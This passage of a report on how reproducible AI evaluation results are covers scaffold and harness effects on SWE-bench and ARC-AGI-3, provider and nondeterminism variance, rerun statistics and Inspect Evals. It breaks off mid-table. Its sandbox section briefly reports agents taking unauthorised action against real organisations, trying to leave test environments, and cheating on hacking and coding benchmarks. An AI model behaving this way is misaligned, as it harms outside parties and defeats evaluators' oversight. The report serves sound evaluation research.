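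In one faulty problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. A programmer who fixes the bug properly but picks another name fails the tests. Another problem describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three. No scaffold can make up for these faults unless it gives the agent information it isn't supposed to have.

Some models had that information anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it correctly recalled the name of a parameter from Django's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the bug report didn't clearly ask for it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of problems or their solutions from memory.

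These faults distort the absolute scores more than the scaffold comparison. GPT-5 had the same training and was graded with the same bad tests in every scaffold, so neither contamination nor bad tests can easily explain an 11-point gap between two of them. The faults may even have narrowed the gap, since a problem that GPT-5 can't solve in any scaffold adds nothing to it.

Scaffolds can still matter for strong models. Epoch AI found that they mattered most for weaker models, but the largest effect comes from one of the strongest models available.

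### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark, describes turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The games don't depend on language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people.

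On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize published two scores for it. "Harness" is ARC Prize's word for a scaffold. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, it was 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
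|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |

The two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember. Suppose Astra works out on move 40 that stepping on a blue tile opens a door. In the Standard harness, Astra can write the rule in a note, which the scaffold carries forward. Without a note, it may have to work out the rule again. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Astra therefore still has access to the rule even if it never wrote a note.

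ARC Prize calls the Standard figure "a consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers". In its launch announcement, OpenAI instead presented the other figure, 99.9%, as evidence that Astra had reached the top of the benchmark.

The choice of scaffold made far more difference than reasoning effort. With no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard one. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, without averaging, so a gap of a point or two between rows shouldn't be taken seriously, and 99.9% is the best of six single runs. But the Provider Adapter is ahead by at least 35 points at every effort level.

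TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Astra is still 55 points ahead, a huge improvement, but 37 points of the apparent 92-point lead came from changing the scaffold.

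OpenAI had already criticized the benchmark's scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It examined Sol's failed attempts and found two causes. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

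OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and its headline figures don't show how much each of the two settings contributed. It also set the new limit at 175,000 tokens rather than characters. OpenAI considers these nearly equivalent because most of the text is game grids, which take about one token per character. ARC Prize's later runs with Astra make the main finding much more credible, because ARC Prize is independent and got an even larger gain with the same two settings.

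### Does memory belong to the model?

ARC Prize and OpenAI don't disagree about the numbers. They disagree about which parts of the system the benchmark ought to test.

ARC Prize wants to know how well the model deals with something new. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with a minimal scaffold and decide for itself what to write down. According to The Decoder, the foundation's paper argues that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game, apparently because the people who built the scaffold had solved the known game for the model.

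OpenAI replies that the plain scaffold puts its models in a situation they weren't trained for. OpenAI trains them to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that discards this reasoning therefore tests the models in a setup that OpenAI's customers don't normally use.

The Duke example is a strong objection to scaffolds built for a particular game, but a much weaker one to the Provider Adapter. Keeping the model's reasoning gives it no information about blue tiles or doors. Astra also got its 99.9% on the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC Prize does have to send these games to the developers' servers to run the test, so they aren't fully private, but it requires the developers not to keep the data. The Provider Adapter score is therefore better evidence of a general ability than the 97.1% was.

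The comparison with people also supports OpenAI to some extent. ARC Prize tries to test humans and AI models in the same way, and its human testers could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier. But they had no scratch pad, while even the Standard harness lets the model keep written notes. Neither scaffold gives the model exactly the conditions the human testers had. ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter runs, so it also depends on the choice of scaffold.

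But the Provider Adapter result can't be used to rank models from different companies unless each company's model gets its own adapter. The Strands Agents team, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The team is advertising its own product, and outsiders have no access to the Semi-Private games, so the score presumably comes from the public ones, which scaffold developers can practise on as often as they like. Still, if even part of the gain is real, the gap between Opus 5 and Astra was much smaller than the gap between 30% and 99.9%.

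The same features can have a much smaller effect on other tasks. OpenAI recommends its newer interface, the Responses API, partly because it can keep a model's reasoning between steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the company reports gains of up to 3% from using it. Keeping the reasoning may matter less in coding because an agent can reread the files to see what it has done. In an unfamiliar game, the rules a model has worked out exist only in its reasoning until they are written down.

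### Which score to publish

A common scaffold makes models easier to compare. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same plain scaffold, Terminus-2, instead of the developers' own. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives fairness as the reason. But like HELM's uniform prompts, a common scaffold may understate what models can do, and may understate some more than others. If model A loses 15 points in the common scaffold and model B loses 5, their ranking can change.

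A scaffold tailored to each model gets closer to that model's limit, but a high score may then reflect only that one company had more engineers working on its scaffold. Epoch AI also warns that evaluators who adjust the scaffold for each model may end up optimising for the test. Trying the adjustments on separate tasks avoids most of this problem.

Epoch AI suggests using a standardised scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Safety testers usually need results from a leading product, because someone who wants to misuse a model won't limit themselves to a simple scaffold.

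The best solution is probably to publish both scores whenever the evaluator can afford it. Epoch AI now lists results for Claude Code and Codex alongside those from its own scaffold, and ARC Prize has promised to report clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a model's score depends on the scaffold. A model that scores 60% in a plain loop and 62% in its developer's product gains little from the product's scaffold. If another model's score rises from 40% to 62%, a tester should expect a better scaffold to raise it again next year, even without a new model.

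Publishing both scores is expensive. Repeating all 12 Astra runs would cost about $360,000 at the prices in ARC Prize's table, and each run cost more than the $10,000 maximum in ARC Prize's own policy. Outsiders can't repeat the runs exactly because they don't have the Semi-Private games, but they can run ARC Prize's open-source code on the public games if they have access keys from ARC Prize and the model's provider. They can also watch recordings of Astra's moves. However, in the scaffold with the better score, OpenAI preserves the model's reasoning in a form that even ARC Prize can't read, so the record of how the model got that score is less complete.

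### When the developer's scaffold is secret

An evaluator can record the version of a public product like Claude Code or Codex and run it in Inspect through the Inspect-SWE extension, as Epoch AI does. If the developer used an internal scaffold and won't share it, the evaluator has to find out as much as possible without it.

The evaluator could start with the logs, which show whether the scaffold gave the agent hints or extra attempts. The evaluator could also choose some new tasks and ask the developer to run the secret scaffold on them under supervision. If the score drops from 97% to 0%, as it did in the Duke tests, the scaffold was built for the old tasks. The evaluator should also run the model in the best public scaffold and report that score separately. The report should not present this as a failed attempt to reproduce the developer's score, because the evaluator tested a different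 system.

Keeping a scaffold secret is a more serious problem when a company reports that its model failed a difficult hacking task than when it reports that the model succeeded. If the company reports success, a safety tester should plan for the possibility that this is true, even without being able to check. A reported failure is reassuring, but a weak scaffold could produce the same result, and nobody outside the company could tell.

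ARC Prize is stricter with outside teams that want it to verify their scores. They have to publish the complete solution, which must run with one click and finish in under 12 hours. ARC Prize then tests it on the Semi-Private games. For ARC-AGI-3, the result must be within 15 points of the score on the public games, which should expose most scaffolds that work only on games their builders have seen. A company that wants to protect its scaffold won't accept these terms, so it can't get the "verified" label.

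### When the sandbox changes

The sandbox affects scores too. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, briefly became famous for beating much larger models on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that the sandbox used to test it contained each project's complete history, including later changes, and that the model had looked up the existing solutions. Epoch AI deletes this later history and gives agents no network access. A second tester who used Epoch AI's scaffold with IQuest-Coder's sandbox could get a much higher score that was mostly worthless as a measure of coding ability.

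Evaluators sometimes have to change the sandbox for safety reasons. Until this summer, the UK's AISI ran some of its hacking tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to see what an attacker could do with a model. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes one hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and on 1 October *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume after three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how AISI designs tests and their environments.

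These changes were clearly necessary, but they make it harder to compare results from before and after. Less internet access will probably lower scores, since an agent can no longer look up a known weakness or download a tool. Some of that drop could make the test more accurate. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and an agent without the internet has fewer ways to find a published solution. A lower score could therefore mean that the agent has lost a legitimate tool, a way to cheat, or both.

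The effect of monitoring on a model's score depends on how the evaluator counts interrupted runs. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If the evaluator counts such a run as a failure, a model that often tries to leave will appear less capable than it is. If the evaluator excludes the run, the score covers only runs in which the model made no such attempt. Reporting the number of interrupted runs separately would be better.

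Changes to the tasks can have the opposite effect. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's new rules for outside testers require sandboxes without internet access and a check on whether each task is possible. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, 5 of them impossible, and a model solves 27. Removing the impossible tasks raises its score from 54% to 60%, even though the model hasn't improved. Since AISI and Anthropic tightened their rules within a few weeks of each other, comparing hacking scores from early and late 2026 may be misleading even if they come from different testers.

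Limits on computing power raise the same difficulty. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both its score and how fast the best models seem to be improving. In the earlier joint exercise with Models E and F, doubling the token limit made hardly any difference, so a limit that is high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next.

METR could run the same models in both set-ups when it moved to Inspect. AISI can't safely do this with its most capable models, because it had to abandon the old set-up. It could use older, weaker models, but the results might not apply to the stronger ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the same change of scaffold affected two models by different amounts, and a change of sandbox probably could too.

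AISI could search the old logs for successful runs in which the agent never used the internet and count only those. The count would give a lower limit for what the old models could have done in the new sandbox, since some of the agents that went online might have succeeded without doing so. This requires no new model calls and puts nobody at risk, but it works only for tasks that AISI hasn't redesigned. For redesigned tasks, starting a new line on the chart would be more honest.

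## Why identical runs give different answers

Even if an evaluator keeps the scaffold, the sandbox and every setting the same, a second run will usually give a slightly different score, and sometimes a very different one. One reason is that an open model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, Zhipu's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider that ran each model. Each score was the average of four runs.

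Scores differed between providers for every model in the test, and the differences were larger for some models than for others. This happened even though anyone can download these models, so in theory every provider serves the same thing.

### The same model from different providers

Epoch AI traced the differences to several faults. Some of them appeared when it called the providers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. (OpenRouter paid for the test runs on its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

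| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The provider turned requests away because too many had arrived | Mainly GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, at DeepInfra, Parasail and several others |
| Answers came back empty or cut off before the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| The real token limit was lower than the advertised one | SiliconFlow and Cerebras, among others |
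| The reasoning setting got lost on the way | gpt-oss at Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |
| The request took longer than ten minutes, or the model repeated itself endlessly | A few responses |

Most of these faults are unrelated to how well the model answers science questions. Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then scored it as a wrong answer. If a model normally gets 79% and the provider rejects 10 of the 198 questions, the score drops by about 4 points, even if the provider runs the model perfectly. Epoch AI resolves such errors before publishing scores, except in extreme cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen to a careless evaluator than of how much the models themselves differ between providers.

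The lost reasoning setting is harder to notice. Bedrock returned ordinary, complete answers, but gpt-oss performed the same whether the evaluator had asked for low, medium or high effort. The evaluator's log would show the requested setting, which in this case wasn't the one the model used.

Token limits caused problems here, as they had in Singapore's first run of GSM8K. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss 120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens. Some providers don't allow that many, so Epoch AI dropped them from the comparison.

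Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is normal, because new models come with bugs that providers fix over time. Demand for independent testing is highest in the first days after a launch, when these bugs are at their worst. A tester who repeats the run two months later may get a higher score from the same weights.

The interface used to call the model can also affect the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports τ-bench scores 23 percentage points higher with its own interface than with the standard one that most providers offer. This is the company's own figure, but an outsider who used the standard interface would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the score was too low.

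Sometimes the fault is on the evaluator's side. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, describes an evaluation that at first seemed to show that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The more likely explanation was a 60-second timeout in Sarkar's own program, which recorded slower responses as connection failures. Models that reason at length before answering can easily take longer than that. In a later check of 11 models, eight returned unusable output because of a 1,500-token cap, and all eight worked with a cap of 8,000. Sarkar withdrew the original finding, but the cause remains unproven because the service had retired the models by then.

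An evaluator can catch most of these faults by counting errors, empty answers and answers cut off at the token limit separately from wrong answers. Comparing the score with one from the developer's own service also helps. However, Epoch AI points out that developers' services often have weaker data protection than other providers, which matters if the test questions are secret.

A provider that returns complete answers from a slightly worse copy of the model is much harder to catch. For example, it may have stored the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. There are ways to detect this, but the evaluator needs a correctly installed copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's software, and control over the random seed, which not every provider allows.

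### Temperature 0 on a busy server

Even at temperature 0 the output varies, because the model's probabilities for the next token change slightly from one request to the next.

To calculate a model's output, the computer adds up very long lists of numbers and rounds as it goes, so the result depends on the order in which it adds them. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale.

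*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a common explanation for why the order of calculations changes is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working at once, and the order depends on which one finishes first. But the programs that calculate a language model's output normally don't depend on which core finishes first. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, for example, gets the same result every time, down to the last bit.

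The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling. Servers process requests from different users together in batches. A large batch provides enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. A server that received exactly the same batch twice would give the same answers, but users cannot control who else is using it.

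These differences are tiny. Usually one token is clearly more likely than the others, so they don't change the output, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked a version of Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

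Both continuations are correct, so a scorer would have marked them the same. Differences in text matter more for models that reason at length, since they build on what they have already written. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the number or type of GPUs can also change the answers.

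### A fix that outsiders can only sometimes use

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the size of the batch. For example, the usual software might divide a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 because four cores are free, and divide it differently when the server is busier. The new version always divides the sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

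The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the ordinary software. Thinking Machines hadn't put much effort into speed, so later versions could well be faster. It published the code with an example for vLLM, an open-source program for running models.

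An institute that tests an open model on its own machines can probably accept 60% more time, but a commercial provider would need a lot more hardware to serve the same number of customers. Outsiders can't apply the fix to a closed model, because the company running it decides how its servers do the arithmetic. They may not be able to choose temperature 0 either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to leave the reasoning models at the providers' default settings because those models didn't let users set a temperature.

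The fix also doesn't guarantee that two institutes get the same output, since a different GPU or software version may round differently. Both would need the same hardware and software. One institute could then check the other's log by regenerating it and looking for the first token that differs. Any mismatch would mean that something in the description of the run was wrong or missing.

Identical output is less useful for measuring ability. If a model is almost equally likely to solve a problem or get it wrong, a fully repeatable run will give the same result every time. Several runs with normal randomness would show that the model succeeds only about half the time.

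### Model names that change their meaning or stop working

Sarkar tested whether open models give the same answer twice when asked to list the rules in a long prompt. Most of the rules were explicitly marked, so the models mainly had to copy them. Sarkar compared the lists from repeated runs by dividing the number of items that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. Model averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 would mean identical lists. In 72% of the combinations of model and prompt, at least one run produced a different list.

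The runs took place between 30 May and 11 June 2026, all through one commercial service. On 17 August, Sarkar requested every model again. Ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone, including four of the eight in the main results. Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study again as specified.

That is true of the study as specified, but a second team could presumably download these open models and run them elsewhere. This would add all the differences between providers to the comparison, so a different result wouldn't mean much. Nobody outside the company can run a closed model elsewhere. Sarkar mentions two researchers who could no longer repeat their own published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

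When a provider replaces the model behind a name without announcing it, users keep getting answers instead of the error message a withdrawn model would produce. Sarkar couldn't verify which weights had produced the answers, and notes that a silent change would have looked exactly like ordinary variation. Some names include what seems to be a date, like deepseek-v4-pro:0813, which makes an accidental mix-up less likely, but users still have to trust that the provider is serving the model it names.

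As a rough check, an evaluator can run the same set of questions at the start and end of a project. If the two scores differ by more than chance would explain, the model or its provider has probably changed.

### How much chance allows

Suppose a model takes GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. It always gets 120 right, always gets 18 wrong, and has a 60% chance of getting each of the other 60 right.

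| Questions | Expected right answers | Variance (in questions²) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 always right | 120 | 0 |
| 18 always wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 60 right 60% of the time | 36 | 60 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4 |
| All 198 | 156 (78.8%) | 14.4 |

The variance of 14.4 gives one run on these same questions a standard error of 3.8 questions, or 1.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two single runs is √2 times as large, or 2.7 points. Two faithful runs will therefore be within about 5 points of each other 95% of the time. If a developer publishes 80% and an outsider gets 76%, the difference is within that range and isn't grounds for complaint.

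The ordinary formula for a score of 78.8% gives a standard error of 2.9 points, because it also includes the luck of which questions ended up on the test. Miller's split separates the two parts. If *pᵢ* is the chance of a right answer on question *i*, *n* the number of questions and *K* the number of runs, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{K}\right)$$

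The first term is the variance between questions, 0.094 in this example. The second is the variance from randomness in the model's answers to each question, 0.073 for a single run. The model's randomness therefore accounts for 44% of the total variance, compared with two thirds in Miller's example. Only the second term makes scores differ between runs on the same questions.

These are the margins for the example model:

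| Developer's runs | Outsider's runs | 95% margin for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 |

In the second row, the outsider does ten times as many runs as in the first, but the margin only shrinks from 5.3 to 3.9 points. Even a thousand runs wouldn't bring it below 3.8, because the developer's single run is still noisy. Developers who want others to be able to confirm their scores closely have to do several runs themselves.

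The table also helps interpret Epoch AI's comparison of providers, which used four runs per provider. For a model like the one in the example, a 2-point gap between two providers could easily be chance. With more providers, chance alone produces a larger gap between the best and the worst. If ten providers all served the model perfectly, the expected gap between their highest and lowest averages would still be about 3 points.

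Nobody knows a real model's true success rate on each question, and the overall score isn't enough to work it out. A model that scores 78.8% could have a 78.8% chance of getting each question right, in which case a single run would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Or it could always get the same 156 questions right, in which case every run would give the same score.

NIST found that models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with questions about small tables of data and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. But the models answered each table question more consistently, and their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. With equal numbers of questions, a rerun of the table task should therefore stay closer to the first score.

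In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each language model is. This method gives narrower error margins for performance on similar questions in general, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST also warns that two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show which is better on questions of that kind. A successful rerun can confirm only the difference on the benchmark's own questions.

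If both sides keep their results for each question, they can compare two single runs more simply. They count the questions answered correctly in one run but not the other, and the square root of that count estimates the standard error of the difference. In the example, about 29 of the 198 questions would change between two runs, and √29 is 5.4 questions, or 2.7 points, as before. This model should produce about that many disagreements, so finding them is no cause for alarm.

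These margins cover random variation only, not faults such as cut-off answers.

### Agents have more chances to go a different way

An agent acts on its own earlier output. If it opens a different file on step 3, it sees different text on step 4, and the two runs may have little in common after that. If an agent has a 99% chance at each step of doing the same thing as in its previous run, its chance of matching the whole run is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, after 50 steps and only 13% after 200. Some of these differences affect the result, but many don't, because the agent can still reach the goal or correct a mistake.

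Rabanser and colleagues tested how often this changes the result. They ran agents built on 15 models through two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that an earlier review had found free of errors. The design called for five runs per task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They measured "outcome consistency" with

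$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs in which the agent solved task *t*. A task that the agent always solves counts as 1, and so does a task that it always fails. One odd result in five runs lowers the task's value to 0.36, and a three-to-two split lowers it to 0.04. (Four readers had spotted a mistake in this calculation as an earlier preprint described it, so anyone who recomputes the figures should use the final version.)

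Detailed results for τ-bench are in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Model | Released | Accuracy (%) | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5 | 0.829 | 5 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3 | 0.795 | 6 of 26 |
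| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5 | 0.761 | 7 of 26 |

Princeton's pages don't include the last column, but it follows from the other figures. Oddly, those figures fit three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, corresponds to 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3). With three runs, a task with mixed results has a value of 1/9, and five such tasks out of 26 give 0.829. The other two models' figures also fit three runs.

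GPT-5.5 solved almost four times as many tasks as Claude 3 Haiku, but it still solved five tasks in some runs and not in others. Haiku's consistency looks good mainly because it failed consistently. These three results differ by only one or two tasks, which is too little to rank the models by consistency. Rabanser and colleagues have stronger evidence for their general conclusion that consistency has improved little in two years while accuracy has risen a lot, because they drew on all 15 models and both benchmarks.

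Five unstable tasks out of 26 are enough to make single runs nearly useless for comparison. They give one run of GPT-5.5 a standard error of roughly 5 points, so two identical runs could score about 14 points apart.

The order of the agents' actions varied more than the choice of actions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.883 for using a similar mix of actions in each run and 0.815 for taking them in a similar order. In a customer-service task, an agent might look up the booking and check the refund rules in every run, but not always in the same order. Comparing two agent logs line by line is therefore a bad idea.

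Rabanser and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to rounding and other effects on the server, but the tests themselves probably contribute too. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and its messages could also vary. On GAIA, the agents use the live web, where pages can change between runs. An outsider who reruns these tests gets the combined variation from all these sources.

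Better models may not solve the problem, at least until they succeed at nearly everything. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Sarkar found that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 0.39 for consistency and the smaller one 0.77 on the same 18 prompts. Two Mistral models did not differ significantly in consistency, so size isn't the only factor.

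### What should count as agreement

It makes more sense to judge a rerun by whether its score is within a stated margin of the first than by whether its output is identical. If identical output were required, the 80 different answers about Feynman would count as a failure, and so would almost every rerun of a closed model. The two sides should choose the margin before the rerun, because afterwards it's tempting to pick one that gives the desired answer.

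The margin should depend on what the result is for. An institute might, for example, change its decision if a model's GPQA score were wrong by 3 points. With the example model and ten runs on each side, chance accounts for up to 1.7 points of the difference between the two averages. If the averages are 1 point apart, the true difference is probably between −0.7 and 2.7 points, so the institute can say the scores agree to within 3 points. If they are 2 points apart, the range extends to 3.7 points, and the institute needs more runs before it can say the scores agree.

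If each side ran the test only once, the same institute couldn't confirm that the two scores agreed to within 3 points, even if they were identical, because the difference between them would be uncertain by 5.3 points either way. The result would be "no significant difference", which is more likely with fewer runs and is easy to mistake for a successful reproduction.

Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times, as Princeton does with five runs, and reporting how much the results for each task vary. It also advises against treating a single run as proof that an agent can do something reliably. Five runs are a reasonable minimum for comparing average scores, but they may be too few for safety tests, where even a rare success matters. An agent that can carry out a dangerous task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a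 third of the time. One institute could therefore report that a model can do the task and another that it can't, after running exactly the same test. Pooling their runs would give them a more accurate estimate of how often the model succeeds.

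## Can published results be checked from the records? A census of Inspect Evals

A replay avoids the randomness that makes reruns differ, but it only works if someone saved and published the model's outputs. In August 2026, Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, and found enough published evidence to recompute a past result for 14 of them (*What Does an Evaluation License?*, 2026).

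Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples. The UK's AISI announced it that November as a joint project with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had kept their benchmark code to themselves, which led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. The collection had more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. The "over 200" often given in descriptions of Inspect Evals is the number of tasks, and one evaluation can contain several.

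In a 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the collection, named UK AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND as users. The request also quotes a UK AISI employee who says that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. This suggests that CAISI has used Inspect for at least some of its tests, and that an error in one person's port of a benchmark could reach several institutes.

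### How a benchmark gets into the collection

Most evaluations in the collection are ports, which are existing benchmarks rewritten for Inspect. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they organised this work. Volunteers joined groups of five to ten engineers, each with one project manager, and had five weeks to port a benchmark. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the method and scoring, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it.

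The volunteer then wrote the code, along with tests for the scorer and any special tools. A partner ran the port on part of the data. Somebody also had to read the logs and confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can produce the same score as a weak model.

The last step was to run a leading model on the port and check that its score matched the published one within 5%. Abbas and colleagues say that larger gaps were fairly common, because benchmark authors often don't publish their exact settings, such as the temperature or the API endpoint. A volunteer whose score is 8 points off can try other temperatures until the scores match, but a match found this way is weak evidence that the port is correct, since the new temperature might be compensating for a bug.

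The check also has to be cheap. The maintainers ask volunteers to run the whole benchmark if they can, but many run only a random part of it, with a limit of $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Suppose the published score is 60% and the volunteer runs 100 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. If "5%" means five percentage points, a perfect port would fail the check about 30% of the time, and a port with a bug that lowers the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. Volunteers have a reason to investigate only when a port fails, so they would sometimes look for bugs in a perfect port and overlook a faulty one that passed.

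Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases. A question-by-question comparison with the original would be more sensitive, but the volunteer would need the original result for each question.

In its funding request, Arcadia Impact said it expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and review code promptly. It had also asked users for feedback and received detailed replies from eight people at UK AISI and CAISI. Some users trusted the ports so little that they repeated the checks themselves. They had found evaluations that crashed, misconfigured tools, and models that cheated without anyone noticing. Arcadia Impact had a reason to emphasise these problems because it was asking for money, but it is very unlikely to have invented complaints from its most important users.

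### What the rules require now

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file for a public register, which links to the code. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change. The evaluations were all in one package but needed different versions of the same software, which caused conflicts. The quality checks also took so much work that the maintainers couldn't keep applying them to every submission.

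The requirements for a new evaluation are now much lower. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* describes the old ones, as they stood in April 2026, and the register's user guide from Inspect Evals describes the new ones:

| | Before the change | In the register |
|---|---|---|
| Report on whether the test measures what it claims to | required | not required |
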